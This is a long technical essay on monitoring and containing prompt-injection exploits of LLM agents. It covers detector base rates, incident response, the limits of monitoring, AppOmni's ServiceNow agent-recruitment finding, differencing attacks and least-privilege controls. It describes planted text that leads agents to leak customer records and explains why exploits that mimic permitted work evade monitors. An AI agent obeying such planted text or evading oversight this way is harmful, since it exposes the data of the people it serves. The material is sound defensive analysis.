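*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the argument to computer security. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. In a million people, the test would correctly flag 99 of the 100 who are ill, but also 9,999 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

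### Bayes' rule for alerts

Bayes' rule turns this into a formula for precision, the share of flagged sessions that are real exploits:

precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of sessions that are exploits, d is the share of exploits that the detector flags, and f is the share of harmless sessions that the detector flags (the false-alarm rate).

Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions. He estimated that an intrusion affects about ten records, so he treated every ten records as one event, which gives two intrusions among 100,000 events. The longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reports these results:

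| Intrusions detected | False-alarm rate per event | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Missing 30% of intrusions lowers precision by only eight percentage points, but a hundredfold increase in false alarms makes nearly every alert false. Axelsson doubted that the detectors of his day could catch at least half of intrusions while raising only one false alarm per 100,000 events.

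Axelsson also expected staff to stop investigating alerts if most were false, even when they had time to check them all. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most lose faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false. Attackers can take advantage of this. Axelsson repeats old advice that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

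### One exploit in 10,000 sessions

For the retailer, assume that one session in 10,000 is an exploit, which means one every five days. Assume also that its detector catches 67% of exploits, as Uber's ADR did on its own benchmark, and flags 0.2% of harmless sessions, about the most that Snowflake's detector could have flagged in production. Then:

precision = (0.0001 × 0.67) / (0.0001 × 0.67 + 0.9999 × 0.002) ≈ 3.2%

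Over five days, the retailer would get about 20 false alarms and have a two-in-three chance of catching the exploit. These assumptions combine results from two systems, and the exploit rate is a guess. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2% |
| The detector catches every exploit | 4.8% |
| The false-alarm rate is 0.02% | 25% |
| One session in 1,000 is an exploit | 25% |
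| One session in 100,000 is an exploit | 0.3% |

The false-alarm rate must be expressed per session, like the exploit rate. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of calls, a harmless session with five calls would have about a 1% chance of a false alarm.

The lack of an alert is weak evidence too. Under the original assumptions, about one unflagged session in 30,000 is a missed exploit. Exploits are so rare that the figure would be only one in 10,000 even with a detector that never flagged anything.

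### What a benchmark can establish

Benchmarks contain far more attacks than real traffic does, so a detector's precision on a benchmark can overstate its precision in use. Li and colleagues report a precision of 92.7% for ADR on AgentDojo, but 38 of the 93 tasks in that test were attacks. If only one session in 10,000 were an exploit and ADR's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, its precision would be 0.18%, or about one real exploit in 550 alerts.

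ADR raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. If the tasks are independent, we can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/260, or 1.15%. At that rate, the chance of no false alarms in 260 tasks would be (1 − 0.0115)^260, or about 5%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/n after n harmless cases with no false alarms.

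The result is therefore compatible with any false-alarm rate from zero to 1.15%. At 1.15%, Uber's 10,000 sessions a day would produce about 115 false alarms. The retailer would get 23 a day, and only about one alert in 170 would be real. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, the retailer would need about 1,500 harmless sessions without a false alarm. To show that it is below one in 100,000, the retailer would need 300,000 such sessions, or 150 days of its traffic.

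Even the 1.15% limit applies only to sessions like those in the benchmark. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate harmless tasks as variants of existing ones, so the 260 tasks may be less informative than 260 unrelated sessions. They also say the benchmark doesn't reflect how often each kind of incident occurs in production, where about half of the alerts were false.

The uncertainty about ADR's detection rate matters much less. ADR detected 28 of 42 attacks, which is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 79%. Under the retailer's assumptions, precision would be 2.5% at the low end of that range and 3.8% at the high end.

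### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake has published a review of 610 internal sessions that its detector flagged, which shows what staff find when they investigate.

| Reviewers' decision | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if every unresolved case were real, precision would be only 8%. The confirmed cases also include blocked attempts and agents that exceeded a legitimate request, so fewer than 21 may have been successful exploits. The similarity to the retailer's 3.2% is a coincidence, since Snowflake's staff do different work and its reviewers counted a wider range of problems. Snowflake warns that the review doesn't measure accuracy in production.

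These figures come from a version of Snowflake's article at a second web address, and the version at the main address omits them. Neither is dated, but the main one is probably newer. It describes a connection to OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was only beginning to preview in August 2026 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, 2026). Its description of the detector also matches the one on Snowflake's product page. The review therefore probably covers an earlier version of the detector. For the current version, Snowflake gives the share of sessions flagged in production but not how many of those alerts were real.

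The older article also mentions an accuracy of 98.2% for fast decision models. Accuracy is the share of all sessions that a detector classifies correctly, so it is a poor measure of how well the detector catches exploits when they are rare. If one session in 10,000 were an exploit, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

Most of the harmless sessions involved work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that neither the kind of action nor the model's confidence could replace knowledge of the context. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should analyse false alarms as closely as real detections. If half of the 561 harmless sessions came from scheduled permission checks, for instance, an exception for those checks would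 raise the confirmed share from 3.4% to about 6%. Attackers could imitate the checks, however, so the exception should cover only the account and schedule that the checks use.

### How signals combine

Staff can raise the precision by combining an alert with other evidence. The calculation is easier with odds, meaning the chance that a session is an exploit divided by the chance that it isn't. For each signal, staff multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of exploits that show the signal divided by the share of harmless sessions that show it.

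For the retailer's detector, the ratio is 67% / 0.2% = 335, which raises the odds from about 1 in 10,000 to 0.034, equivalent to the 3.2% chance calculated earlier. Suppose staff then find that the agent sent data to someone other than the requesting customer, and that this happens in 80% of the flagged exploits but only 2% of the false alarms. The ratio for this finding is 40, which raises the odds to about 1.3 and the chance of an exploit to 57%.

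Multiplying the ratios like this works only if the signals are independent of each other, both among exploits and among harmless sessions. Signals with the same cause add much less evidence. For example, reading more than 12 customers' records and returning more than 90 rows might each occur in 60% of exploits and 1% of harmless sessions. Multiplying their ratios would give 3,600, but if the two always occur together, the combined ratio is still 60.

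| Evidence | Exploits | Harmless sessions | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 60% | 1% | 60 | 0.6% |
| Both, if independent | 36% | 0.01% | 3,600 | 26% |
| Both, if they usually occur together | 50% | 0.8% | 62.5 | 0.6% |

A large read tends to cause both signals, so the bottom row is more realistic, and the row count adds almost no evidence. The retailer has thousands of harmless sessions in which to measure how often the signals overlap. Measuring the overlap in exploits is harder and may require staged attacks.

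Several language models that review the same transcript can make the same mistake. A signal from a different log, such as a database query that matches no call recorded at the host, is usually more independent.

Snowflake plans to add signals from Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests to OpenAI's models. These signals identify the type of suspected activity without revealing the prompts or replies, so Snowflake's customers would have to investigate using their own records. The signals could provide new evidence when an attacker spreads the work over many requests, but they would overlap with Snowflake's own detector when both react to the same conversation.

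### From an anomaly to a confirmed exploit

Snowflake's reviewers decided each case by examining the original request, the agent's actions, any evidence of authorisation and the outcome. The retailer's staff could look for four kinds of evidence, though each also has an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent read text that asked for what it then did | A legitimate instruction or a security test |
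| Private data reached an outsider | The agent chose the wrong ticket by mistake |
| The user denies requesting the action | The user has forgotten, or the agent misunderstood |
| The same pattern appears in other sessions | A model upgrade changed the agent's behaviour |

Planted text is strong evidence of exploitation only if the agent read it before the suspicious call and the text asks for the same data or names the same destination as the call. If the agent read the instructions and ignored them, someone tried to exploit the agent but failed. In session 1174, the query and the recipient both matched the planted text, which is much stronger evidence than any one of the three alone.

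Staff should ask the user whether she requested the action, using a phone number or email address that the retailer already had. If an attacker has taken over her account, a message in the ticket would go to him. Her denial is weaker evidence if she gained from the action, since a malicious user would deny it too. If the user is the attacker, there may be no planted text, and staff have to establish that he requested data he wasn't entitled to.

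### Responding in order

The retailer should pause a suspicious session without waiting to confirm an exploit. The host stops running the session's calls and holds back any unsent reply, but keeps the prompt because investigators may need it. Other sessions can continue.

The next step is to deal with the credentials. The support agent's sessions all share `support_svc`, so disabling that account would stop the agent for every customer. If the host gave each session its own temporary token, staff could revoke only the affected session's token. An attacker who planted text usually doesn't see the password, so holding the session may be enough to stop him. But if the agent could have read the password, or the database log contains queries that don't match any call at the host, the retailer should replace the password. Staff should also close open connections, because many databases let them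 continue after a password change. Any passwords or keys in the exposed data need replacing too. At Uber, Li and colleagues' team asked the owners of exposed credentials to replace them.

Before changing the data, staff should copy the call records, prompts and database log to separate storage that the 30-day deletion rule doesn't cover. They should also save the delivery note, since customer 31407 may still be able to edit it. Then they can hide the note from the agent, since the next session that reads order 77120 could otherwise repeat the exploit. Snowflake requires reviewers to give a reason for every decision and keeps the old entry when someone adds a new one, which is useful if a case reopens months later.

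To find out whose details were exposed, staff need the rows that the query originally returned. Running `SELECT name, email, address FROM customers LIMIT 300` again could return different customers, because the query doesn't specify an order. The stored result shows whose details the agent read, and the reply to ticket 5519 shows whose details the attacker received. If the retailer no longer has either record, it may have to treat every customer in the table as potentially affected.

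After this, staff can reverse the agent's writes, for example by deleting the reply on ticket 5519. For a damaged table, they can restore a backup to a separate database and copy back only the affected rows, which preserves the orders that other customers have placed since. In *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day*, Ramadoss recommends keeping backups in storage that nobody can alter, to protect against harmful agent actions. He is a product manager at Snowflake, which sells such backups. Unlike at PocketOS, the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to delete the backups.

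Finally, staff should search for other sessions that read text from customer 31407, sent data to his tickets or ran similar queries. The base rate of exploits is much higher among these sessions. If one in ten of the sessions that read his text is an exploit, 97% of the alerts on those sessions will be real. About 3.5% of the unflagged sessions will also be exploits, so staff should read those too.

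### Detecting an exploit in time

ADR collects its data once an hour, so the detector can examine an exploit only after an average delay of half an hour. The analysis took an average of 18.5 seconds per task in Li and colleagues' benchmark. For some of the incidents described earlier, the table shows the chance that an hourly collection would happen during the incident.

| Activity | Duration | Chance of a collection during it |
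|---|---|---|
| The deletion at PocketOS | 9 seconds | 0.25% |
| One session of the support agent | 3 minutes | 5% |
| The bulk job at Cloudflare | 3 minutes 22 seconds | 6% |
| The attacker's whole visit to Cloudflare's Salesforce data | About 4.5 days | Over 100 collections |

Hourly collection is frequent enough to catch someone who explores a system for days, if staff act on the early alerts, but it will usually be too late to stop a single short session. ADR's collector takes only about a fifth of a second per run, so it could probably run more often, but even collecting every minute would usually be too late to stop a nine-second deletion.

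To prevent such an action, the host has to check the call before running it. ADR's full analysis may be too slow for this. Its screening stage took 2.3 seconds per task but settled only 41% of tasks by itself, and tasks that needed deeper analysis took about 30 seconds. Uber's hooks instead use simple pattern matching, which Li and colleagues say misses attacks that can't be detected without understanding the tools, the context or company policy. Credential alerts had also become too numerous for staff to review by hand, which was another reason to automate the response.

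### When to stop the agent automatically

At a precision of 3.2%, the retailer would interrupt about 30 harmless sessions for every exploit it stopped. This can still be worthwhile if interruptions are cheap:

stop if precision × loss prevented > (1 − precision) × cost of an interruption

If a ten-minute delay costs the retailer $5, holding a flagged session is worthwhile when an exploit would cause more than about $150 of damage. Exposing 300 people's addresses would almost certainly cost more than that. The retailer would delay about four harmless customers a day. The calculation assumes someone reviews the session within ten minutes. If nobody works at night, a customer might wait until morning, so the host could hand her ticket to a person and let the agent continue with other tickets.

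Disabling `support_svc` automatically would be much more disruptive. Four false alarms a day, with a 15-minute stoppage for each, would leave the retailer without its agent for an hour a day, and each stoppage would interrupt about 20 sessions. A person should usually decide whether to disable it, after finding planted text or signs of a stolen password. The retailer could still disable it automatically for signals that almost never occur in harmless work, such as a successful login by `support_svc` from an unknown machine.

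An attacker could also set off alarms on purpose. If one suspicious message could shut down the whole agent, any customer could stop the retailer's support service by sending one. The host can limit this by pausing only the session that raised the alarm. The attacker then mostly delays his own ticket, although text planted in other people's orders could still delay theirs.

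## Why monitoring is limited when the access is permitted

All these responses depend on an alert, and some exploits may never cause one. The argument that monitoring can't catch every exploit has three premises:

1. A monitor decides from the record of a session, so it treats two sessions with identical records alike.
2. An exploited agent, like any confused deputy, uses permissions it already has, so its calls succeed as usual.
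3. Some exploited sessions leave the same record as some legitimate ones.

No rule applied to the record can therefore separate those exploited sessions from the legitimate ones they match. A language model judging them may give different answers for identical records, but it would flag both kinds equally often. The second premise makes the third more plausible, because permitted calls don't produce the refusals that might expose an attacker. The argument doesn't show how many exploited sessions have a legitimate match.

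### Two sessions with the same record

Suppose the retailer lets its support agent help people whom a customer has asked to track down a parcel. A man writes that his mother wants him to find out where her parcel went. The agent reads her order, opens her customer file and quotes her address in its reply. If the man is actually a stranger who wants to know where the customer lives, the session is an exploit. But it contains the same calls, row counts and destination as a session in which the story is true, and the men's messages could be identical.

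Whether an exploit matches a legitimate session depends on what the retailer records. The table also includes a session in which planted text makes the agent send the mother's address to someone else's ticket.

| Why the agent opened her file | Log of database reads | Host's full record |
|---|---|---|
| Her son is helping her | One order and one customer file | A request from her son |
| A stranger claims to be her son | The same | The same |
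| Planted text told it to | The same | The planted text and another person's ticket |

The retailer could flag every session in which the agent opens a customer's file for a relative. If it received 20 honest requests like this a day and one dishonest one a month, staff would investigate about 600 false alarms for each exploit.

### The most that any detector can catch

Many exploits will resemble harmless sessions without matching them exactly. A general limit on detection uses the total variation distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. To calculate it, list every possible record, find those that are more common among exploited sessions than harmless ones, and add up the differences in frequency. The distance is 0 if the two groups of sessions produce the same mix of records and 1 if they have no records in common. For any detector:

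detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

A detector's detection rate is the share of exploited sessions it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions it flags. The gap between the two rates is largest when the detector flags exactly the records that are more common in exploited sessions than in harmless ones. That largest gap is the total variation distance between the distributions of records from the two kinds of session. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) applies the same limit to what an attacker can learn from artificially generated data, and shows that some pairs of distributions reach it.

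If the distance is 0.10 and the retailer accepts a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the detector can catch at most 10.2% of exploits. It may catch far fewer, as this invented example with the same distance shows.

| Record of the session | Harmless sessions | Exploited sessions | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 84.0% | −10.0 |
| Slightly unusual | 5.8% | 13.0% | +7.2 |
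| Very unusual | 0.2% | 3.0% | +2.8 |

A detector that flags both kinds of unusual session catches 16% of exploits and reaches the limit, but it also flags 6% of harmless sessions, or 120 a day. A detector that flags only the very unusual sessions flags 0.2% of harmless sessions but catches only 3% of exploits.

Even at 10.2%, the alerts would be of little use to the retailer. If one session in 10,000 is an exploit, the detector would catch about one exploit every seven weeks, and staff would investigate nearly 200 false alarms in that time.

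The figure of 0.10 is only an illustration. A detector's test results give a lower bound on the distance for the sessions tested. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) blocked 96.8% of attacks in its larger collection and wrongly stopped 3.6% of harmless sessions, so the distance there was at least about 0.93. A poor result wouldn't show that the distance was small, because a better detector might exist.

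Malicious calls could differ less from normal ones in live traffic than in a test, because attackers may imitate normal use. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that Agent-Sentry remains vulnerable to attacks that match both the usual pattern of calls and the user's apparent intent.

### Recording more

The best objection to the first premise is that the retailer chooses what goes into the record. Adding a field can't reduce the total variation distance, because a detector can ignore the field, and a useful field can greatly increase the distance. In the mother's case, recording the text the agent read and the owner of the destination ticket distinguishes the planted-text attack from the son's request.

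Sequeira and Iqbal suggest adding people's roles and permissions to Agent-Sentry's record, along with company rules such as spending limits. A $900 refund might look normal unless the record shows that the employee who requested it can approve no more than $200.

More fields don't help when the relevant fact isn't in any of the company's systems. Only the mother knows whether she asked the man for help. The host could message her and wait for her answer, which would then be in the record, but this would also delay honest relatives.

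Malicious users with real entitlements are even harder to detect. Suppose an employee handles delivery complaints and may open any customer's file to do so. He uses the agent to look up a former partner who has moved away. His role, his permissions and the type of request are all normal, and she may have a genuine complaint open. He isn't entitled to use her address for private purposes, but the record doesn't show why he looked her up. The retailer could notice if he looked up hundreds of people, but he only needs to look up one.

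### Agents with little normal behaviour

Monitoring is less limited when an agent has a narrow job, even if the agent uses only permissions it already has, because fewer legitimate sessions resemble an exploited one. Sequeira and Iqbal argue that companies build most agents for particular jobs that don't require every possible combination of calls. An email agent may be able to forward a message and then delete it, but users rarely want this, so the combination could mean that someone is stealing the message and hiding the evidence.

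The retailer could benefit in the same way if an agent only ever reported delivery dates, because any read of an address would then be an anomaly. But the support agent has to read addresses to do its job, so an attacker can get one through the agent's normal behaviour.

Narrow agents are also vulnerable when users leave decisions to untrusted content. If a user says "pay the bill in this file", the file supplies the account number and the amount. A false bill can then lead to the same kind of payment as a genuine one, with every value taken from the file the user named. The monitor can tell them apart only if it has other evidence about the supplier, such as an account number the company has already verified.

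Treating every value from a file as suspicious stops too much legitimate work. This contributed to Agent-Sentry's poor result on unfamiliar requests, where its tree-based version allowed between 45.5% (shopping agent) and 83.3% (travel agent) of harmless sessions. Sequeira and Iqbal think real users would usually name at least one detail themselves, so they consider this test harsher than normal use.

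Sequeira and Iqbal also tested CaMeL, a stricter defence that works out the permitted calls and data flows from the user's request. It blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of harmless sessions. They were comparing it with their own system, but the result shows how much useful work a tight limit can prevent.

### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

An agent with a narrow job can still cause wide damage if it can ask other agents for help. ServiceNow sells software for running help desks and other internal services, and agents on its AI platform, Now Assist, can find and call one another. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed that an attacker could exploit this by planting text for an agent to read.

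In AppOmni's published account, Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. He put instructions in one of that user's tickets, and an administrator then used an agent that categorises tickets. The agent enlisted a second agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, the agents emailed data out and gave a malicious user an administrator's role.

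The permission checks passed because, by default, the agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the session. Three other defaults let the agents cooperate: the available models supported cooperation, ServiceNow put agents deployed to the same channel in one team, and it made each published agent visible to the others. Costello found that the attack worked only when the agents' tools could run without a person's approval.

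ServiceNow says the system works as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly (The Hacker News, 2025). AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* adds that ServiceNow emailed customers about the risks and credited Costello, but left the feature on by default. The article presents the design as a reasonable way to combine specialised agents. Costello thinks customers should have to turn the feature on themselves, though he accepts that requiring human approval would undercut the automation they want.

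The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, classifies the finding as risk research, not an incident. The finding therefore shows what the agents could do under those settings but is not evidence that criminals have done it.

Costello recommends comparing the tools the agents used with the original task. In his test, this should have exposed the attack, because categorising a ticket doesn't require copying one ticket into another. The comparison would be less clear if the administrator had asked the agent to resolve the ticket, since help-desk staff may legitimately copy a solution from an earlier one. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for actions that don't fit their task, but Costello gives no detection or false-alarm rates for it.

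### Attackers who have to experiment

David C objects that a session that looks normal may follow failed attempts that looked suspicious. The final session may match a legitimate one, but in his view the monitor doesn't have to judge it in isolation from those attempts.

Repeated attempts also give the monitor more to compare. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) studies how well a detector can separate machine-written text from human writing, and proves that the task gets easier with more samples from the same source. The result applies to sessions too. If the distance for one session is δ, then for n independent sessions:

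distance ≥ 1 − 2 × exp(−nδ²/2)

With δ = 0.10, the formula guarantees nothing for fewer than 139 sessions, because the right-hand side is negative. It guarantees a distance of at least 0.84 after 500 sessions and 0.98 after 1,000. A detector that analyzed all 1,000 sessions together could therefore tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, even though it could barely do so from a single session.

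This assumes that the monitor can identify which sessions come from the same source, and that the source exploits the agent in every session or in none. If an analyst misuses the agent in only one session out of ten, the average distance per session falls from 0.10 to 0.01. Because the formula squares the distance, the monitor then needs 100 times as many sessions for the same guarantee. Most of the retailer's customers write too rarely to ever produce enough sessions.

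Some attackers don't need practice. The stranger who claims to be the woman's son can succeed with his first message, and the employee who looks up his former partner already knows how the agent works.

Failed attempts may also leave no failed calls. If planted text succeeds one of the nine times an agent reads it, the agent may have ignored it the other eight times and done its normal work. To detect those failed attempts, the retailer has to look for the planted text itself.

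### Harm in the reply

An attack may not require any suspicious tool call. Sequeira and Iqbal did not design Agent-Sentry to stop attacks that affect only the agent's answer. For example, planted text might make an agent summarise an email wrongly or give the user a link to a fraudulent website. In both cases, the agent reads an email it was supposed to read and takes no later action that the system could check.

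Agent-Sentry excludes two other problems. One is jailbreaking, in which the user manipulates the model to get round its restrictions. Agent-Sentry assumes that the user is trustworthy, so it isn't designed for a customer who attacks the agent directly. The other is ambiguity, such as a request to "pay the bill" when there are several invoices. The agent may pay the wrong one, but the request doesn't establish which payment the user authorised.

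The retailer's agent replies to tickets through a tool call, so the host can check the links in a reply before sending it. An internal agent that answers analysts on screen may reply without a tool call, in which case the retailer would have to log and check the final reply separately.

Ordinary code can check a link by comparing its web address with a list of known ones, but a monitor can't tell whether a summary is accurate without comparing it with the source. Even that comparison is inconclusive if the attacker wrote part of the source. The earlier tests of data agents showed that an agent can read all the right tables and still report the wrong number because of false rules planted in documents.

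### Learning one salary from two totals

Even accurate answers to permitted questions can reveal protected data, as the two tax totals did in an earlier example. Suppose the retailer lets managers ask an internal agent for the total pay of any group of at least ten people, but not for anyone's individual salary. A manager asks two questions:

- The total for all 12 people in the warehouse office is $720,000.
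- The total for everyone in that office except Maria is $655,000.

Maria therefore earns $65,000. Both questions cover more than ten people, so the rule allows them. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) calls this a differencing attack and uses it to show that a minimum group size doesn't protect individuals.

A manager could ask both questions for a good reason, such as estimating the payroll after Maria leaves, and the record would look the same as if the motive were bad. But the retailer can work out that the answers reveal a salary without knowing the motive. Query auditing checks whether a series of answers discloses something that the rules protect.

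Looking for pairs of groups that differ by one person isn't enough. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with yes-or-no values. Suppose the agent will say how many people in a group have received a disciplinary warning, but not who they are:

| Group | Number with a warning |
|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Carl | 1 |
| Ben and Dina | 1 |
| Ana and Dina | 1 |

The last two counts mean that Ana and Ben each have the opposite status to Dina, so they have the same status as each other. They can't both have a warning, because the first group has only one. So neither does, and the people with warnings are Carl and Dina. The three answers reveal all four people's records, although no group is another group with one person added.

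With salaries, three totals for these groups wouldn't normally determine anyone's pay, because many combinations of amounts would fit the totals. An auditor therefore has to consider which values are possible as well as which questions people have asked.

### What research on query auditing proved

An auditor can work offline, checking a log after the agent has answered, or online, checking each question before the agent answers. Online auditing can prevent a disclosure, but refusing a question may itself reveal information.

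Shmatikov illustrates this with an example by the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A manager learns that three people earn $180,000 in total, then asks for the highest of the three salaries. The auditor refuses only if the answer would reveal someone's pay. If the highest salary were $70,000, the manager wouldn't know whose it was, so the auditor would answer. If the auditor refuses, the manager can therefore conclude that all three earn exactly $60,000.

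In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution called simulatable auditing. The auditor uses only the questions and earlier answers, not the actual salaries, to decide whether to refuse. The manager could have worked out the decision himself, so he learns nothing new from it. However, the auditor also refuses some safe questions. In the example, it would refuse to give the highest salary whatever the three people earned, because their salaries could have been equal. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposed a method that also prevents refusals from disclosing information and handles a mixture of totals, highest values, lowest values and other statistics.

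An offline alert that only the security team receives doesn't give the manager this clue. But by then he already has the answer.

Auditing can also take too much computing. For data in which each value comes from a finite list, such as yes or no, Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) identified all the classes of statistical query that an auditor can check efficiently, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They proved that auditing is coNP-complete for all other classes, assuming a conjecture that was then unproven. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for any coNP-complete problem. In the worst case, the work may roughly double with each extra person in the database.

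Dwork and Roth point out that if the query language is rich enough, there may be no algorithm that can always decide whether two queries form a differencing attack, in which case faster computers wouldn't help. An auditor can still recognise some attacks. The two questions about Maria, for example, are easy to catch if the log lists the people in each group. But it is hard to guarantee the right decision for every query that a model might write.

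Auditors can make the problem manageable by accepting a weaker guarantee. Shmatikov describes a test by Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan for yes-or-no data. It checks whether each person has a partner with the opposite value who appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping the partners' values wouldn't change any answer, so if everyone has a partner, the answers can't reveal anyone's value. An auditor that answers only when this test succeeds protects each person's value but refuses some harmless questions.

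*Auditing SQL Queries* (Motwani, Nabar and Thomas, 2008) studies a problem closer to the retailer's. An auditor starts with a definition of the data that should have stayed secret and checks a batch of past SQL queries against it. The paper compares several criteria for calling a batch suspicious, which differ in how much disclosure they detect and how hard they are to apply.

All these methods depend on a correct description of what the answers imply. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* addresses cases in which permitted data reveals protected data because the values depend on each other. For example, if everyone in a job grade gets the same salary, a manager who can read Maria's grade and one colleague's salary could work out hers. An auditor without a record of the pay scale would miss this. It would also miss what two managers could learn by pooling their answers, unless it examined their queries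 together.

Dwork and Roth prefer adding random noise to the answers, so that the results are almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data is included. If each payroll total could be wrong by tens of thousands of dollars, subtracting one from the other would reveal little about Maria's salary. But the manager would also get a less accurate payroll estimate, and repeated questions would still gradually weaken the protection.

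## Permissions and decoy records that make misuse easier to see

When an exploit leaves the same record as legitimate work, a company can narrow the agent's permissions so that more exploits depend on a call the database or API will refuse. The refusal protects the data and stands out in the logs far more than a permitted call does.

Security engineers call this principle least privilege. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) defines it as granting only the rights essential to a task and removing any extra rights as soon as the action that needed them is complete. But according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent can typically call all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them.

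### Limiting the agent to one customer

Suppose the retailer replaces the support agent's shared account with an API limited to the customer who opened the ticket. The host takes her customer number from her login, so nothing in a message can change it. The API returns only her record and the orders she placed or is due to receive, and it accepts replies only on her tickets.

| What happens | Shared account | Access limited to one customer |
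|---|---|---|
| Planted text asks for 300 customers' details | Succeeds | Refused |
| A man asks for his neighbour's address | Succeeds | Refused |
| A stranger claims to be a customer's son | Succeeds | Refused |
| Planted text sends the customer's own address to ticket 5519 | Succeeds | Read allowed, reply refused |
| Planted text makes the agent give a false delivery date | Succeeds | Succeeds |
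| A customer's real son asks about her parcel | Succeeds | Refused |

Four of the five exploits now fail and leave a refusal in the log. The fifth, giving a false delivery date, still works because it doesn't require anyone else's data.

The main drawback is that the real son is refused too, which makes a refusal a weaker sign of exploitation. Assume, as before, that one session in 10,000 is an exploit, and that 80% of exploits now cause a refusal. If 20 honest relatives a day are also refused, only about 0.8% of the sessions with refusals are exploits. If customers can authorise relatives in their account settings, and harmless refusals fall to one a day, the share rises to about 14%. The retailer should count sessions with refusals rather than individual refusals, because one session can produce several. Errico and colleagues warn that an agent may respond to a blocked operation by trying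 other routes.

### Running under the user's permissions

An internal agent can make each call with the permissions of the employee who requested the work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes the usual mechanism, an OAuth token exchange. The host swaps the employee's token for one that identifies both the employee and the agent. If the agent passes work to a second agent, the new token can list the whole chain. The log then shows whose request led to each refused call.

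The exchange records the chain but doesn't reduce the permissions at each step, restrict combinations of calls or account for the agent's earlier actions. Planted text can still make the agent misuse the employee's own rights, as in Naik and colleagues' attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a booking assistant that reads instructions planted in a calendar event.

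### Limits on rows and columns

A database can also enforce limits itself, but how it does so affects how easily misuse can be detected. PostgreSQL's row-level security omits from query results any rows that an account may not see. The query in session 1174 would return one customer instead of 300, with no error. A request for a neighbour's record would return nothing, just like a request for a record that doesn't exist. The retailer would have to look for queries that name another customer's number or don't filter by customer.

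Column limits are more visible, since PostgreSQL refuses the whole query if it includes a forbidden column. An attempt to read dates of birth would produce an error. A harmless `SELECT *` would too, so the retailer should tell the model to name the columns it needs.

Prompt instructions are a poor substitute for either limit. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark in which even GPT-4.1 struggled to follow several interacting access rules. Newer models may do better, but a database applies its rules regardless of what text the model has been given.

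Hiding a column can also keep planted text away from the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest hiding event descriptions from the booking assistant when it only needs free time slots. The retailer could hide delivery notes too, but then its agent couldn't tell a customer that the sender had asked the driver to leave her parcel next door.

### Credentials that expire with the task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends granting access to sensitive systems only for the duration of the immediate task, and cancelling active tokens if an anomaly detector flags the agent. If the support agent's token expired when the session closed, a thief who tried it the next day would be refused. That attempt would be a strong sign of misuse, since there is little innocent reason to use an expired token apart from a delayed retry. Expiry might not have stopped the Drift thefts, because an intruder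 inside the cloud environment that stores tokens may be able to obtain new ones.

Expiry times are hard to set. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a token can outlast its task or expire halfway through it. Asking people to renew access too often makes them approve requests without thinking. The paper also suggests limiting how many times a token can be used, because a call that is appropriate as the first step may not be appropriate as the fiftieth.

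The host can also keep the credential away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes MiniScope, which passes on an agent's requests during a session without giving the agent a reusable credential. A hijacked agent could still misuse the connection but would have no reusable credential to send to an attacker.

### Quotas on records

With a quota, the system refuses unusually large reads. To enforce the retailer's limit of 50 customers per session, the host has to count the customers in each result before passing it to the model. Otherwise, the agent would already have all 300 records when the alarm went off.

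Wu (2026), in *FactGate*, explains why simple counters work badly. An agent that reads the same page twice uses up a row quota without learning anything new, while a total over a million rows counts as one row. FactGate is a gateway that counts distinct facts across a whole task, including any work the agent delegates. It has three budgets:

- the values it returns
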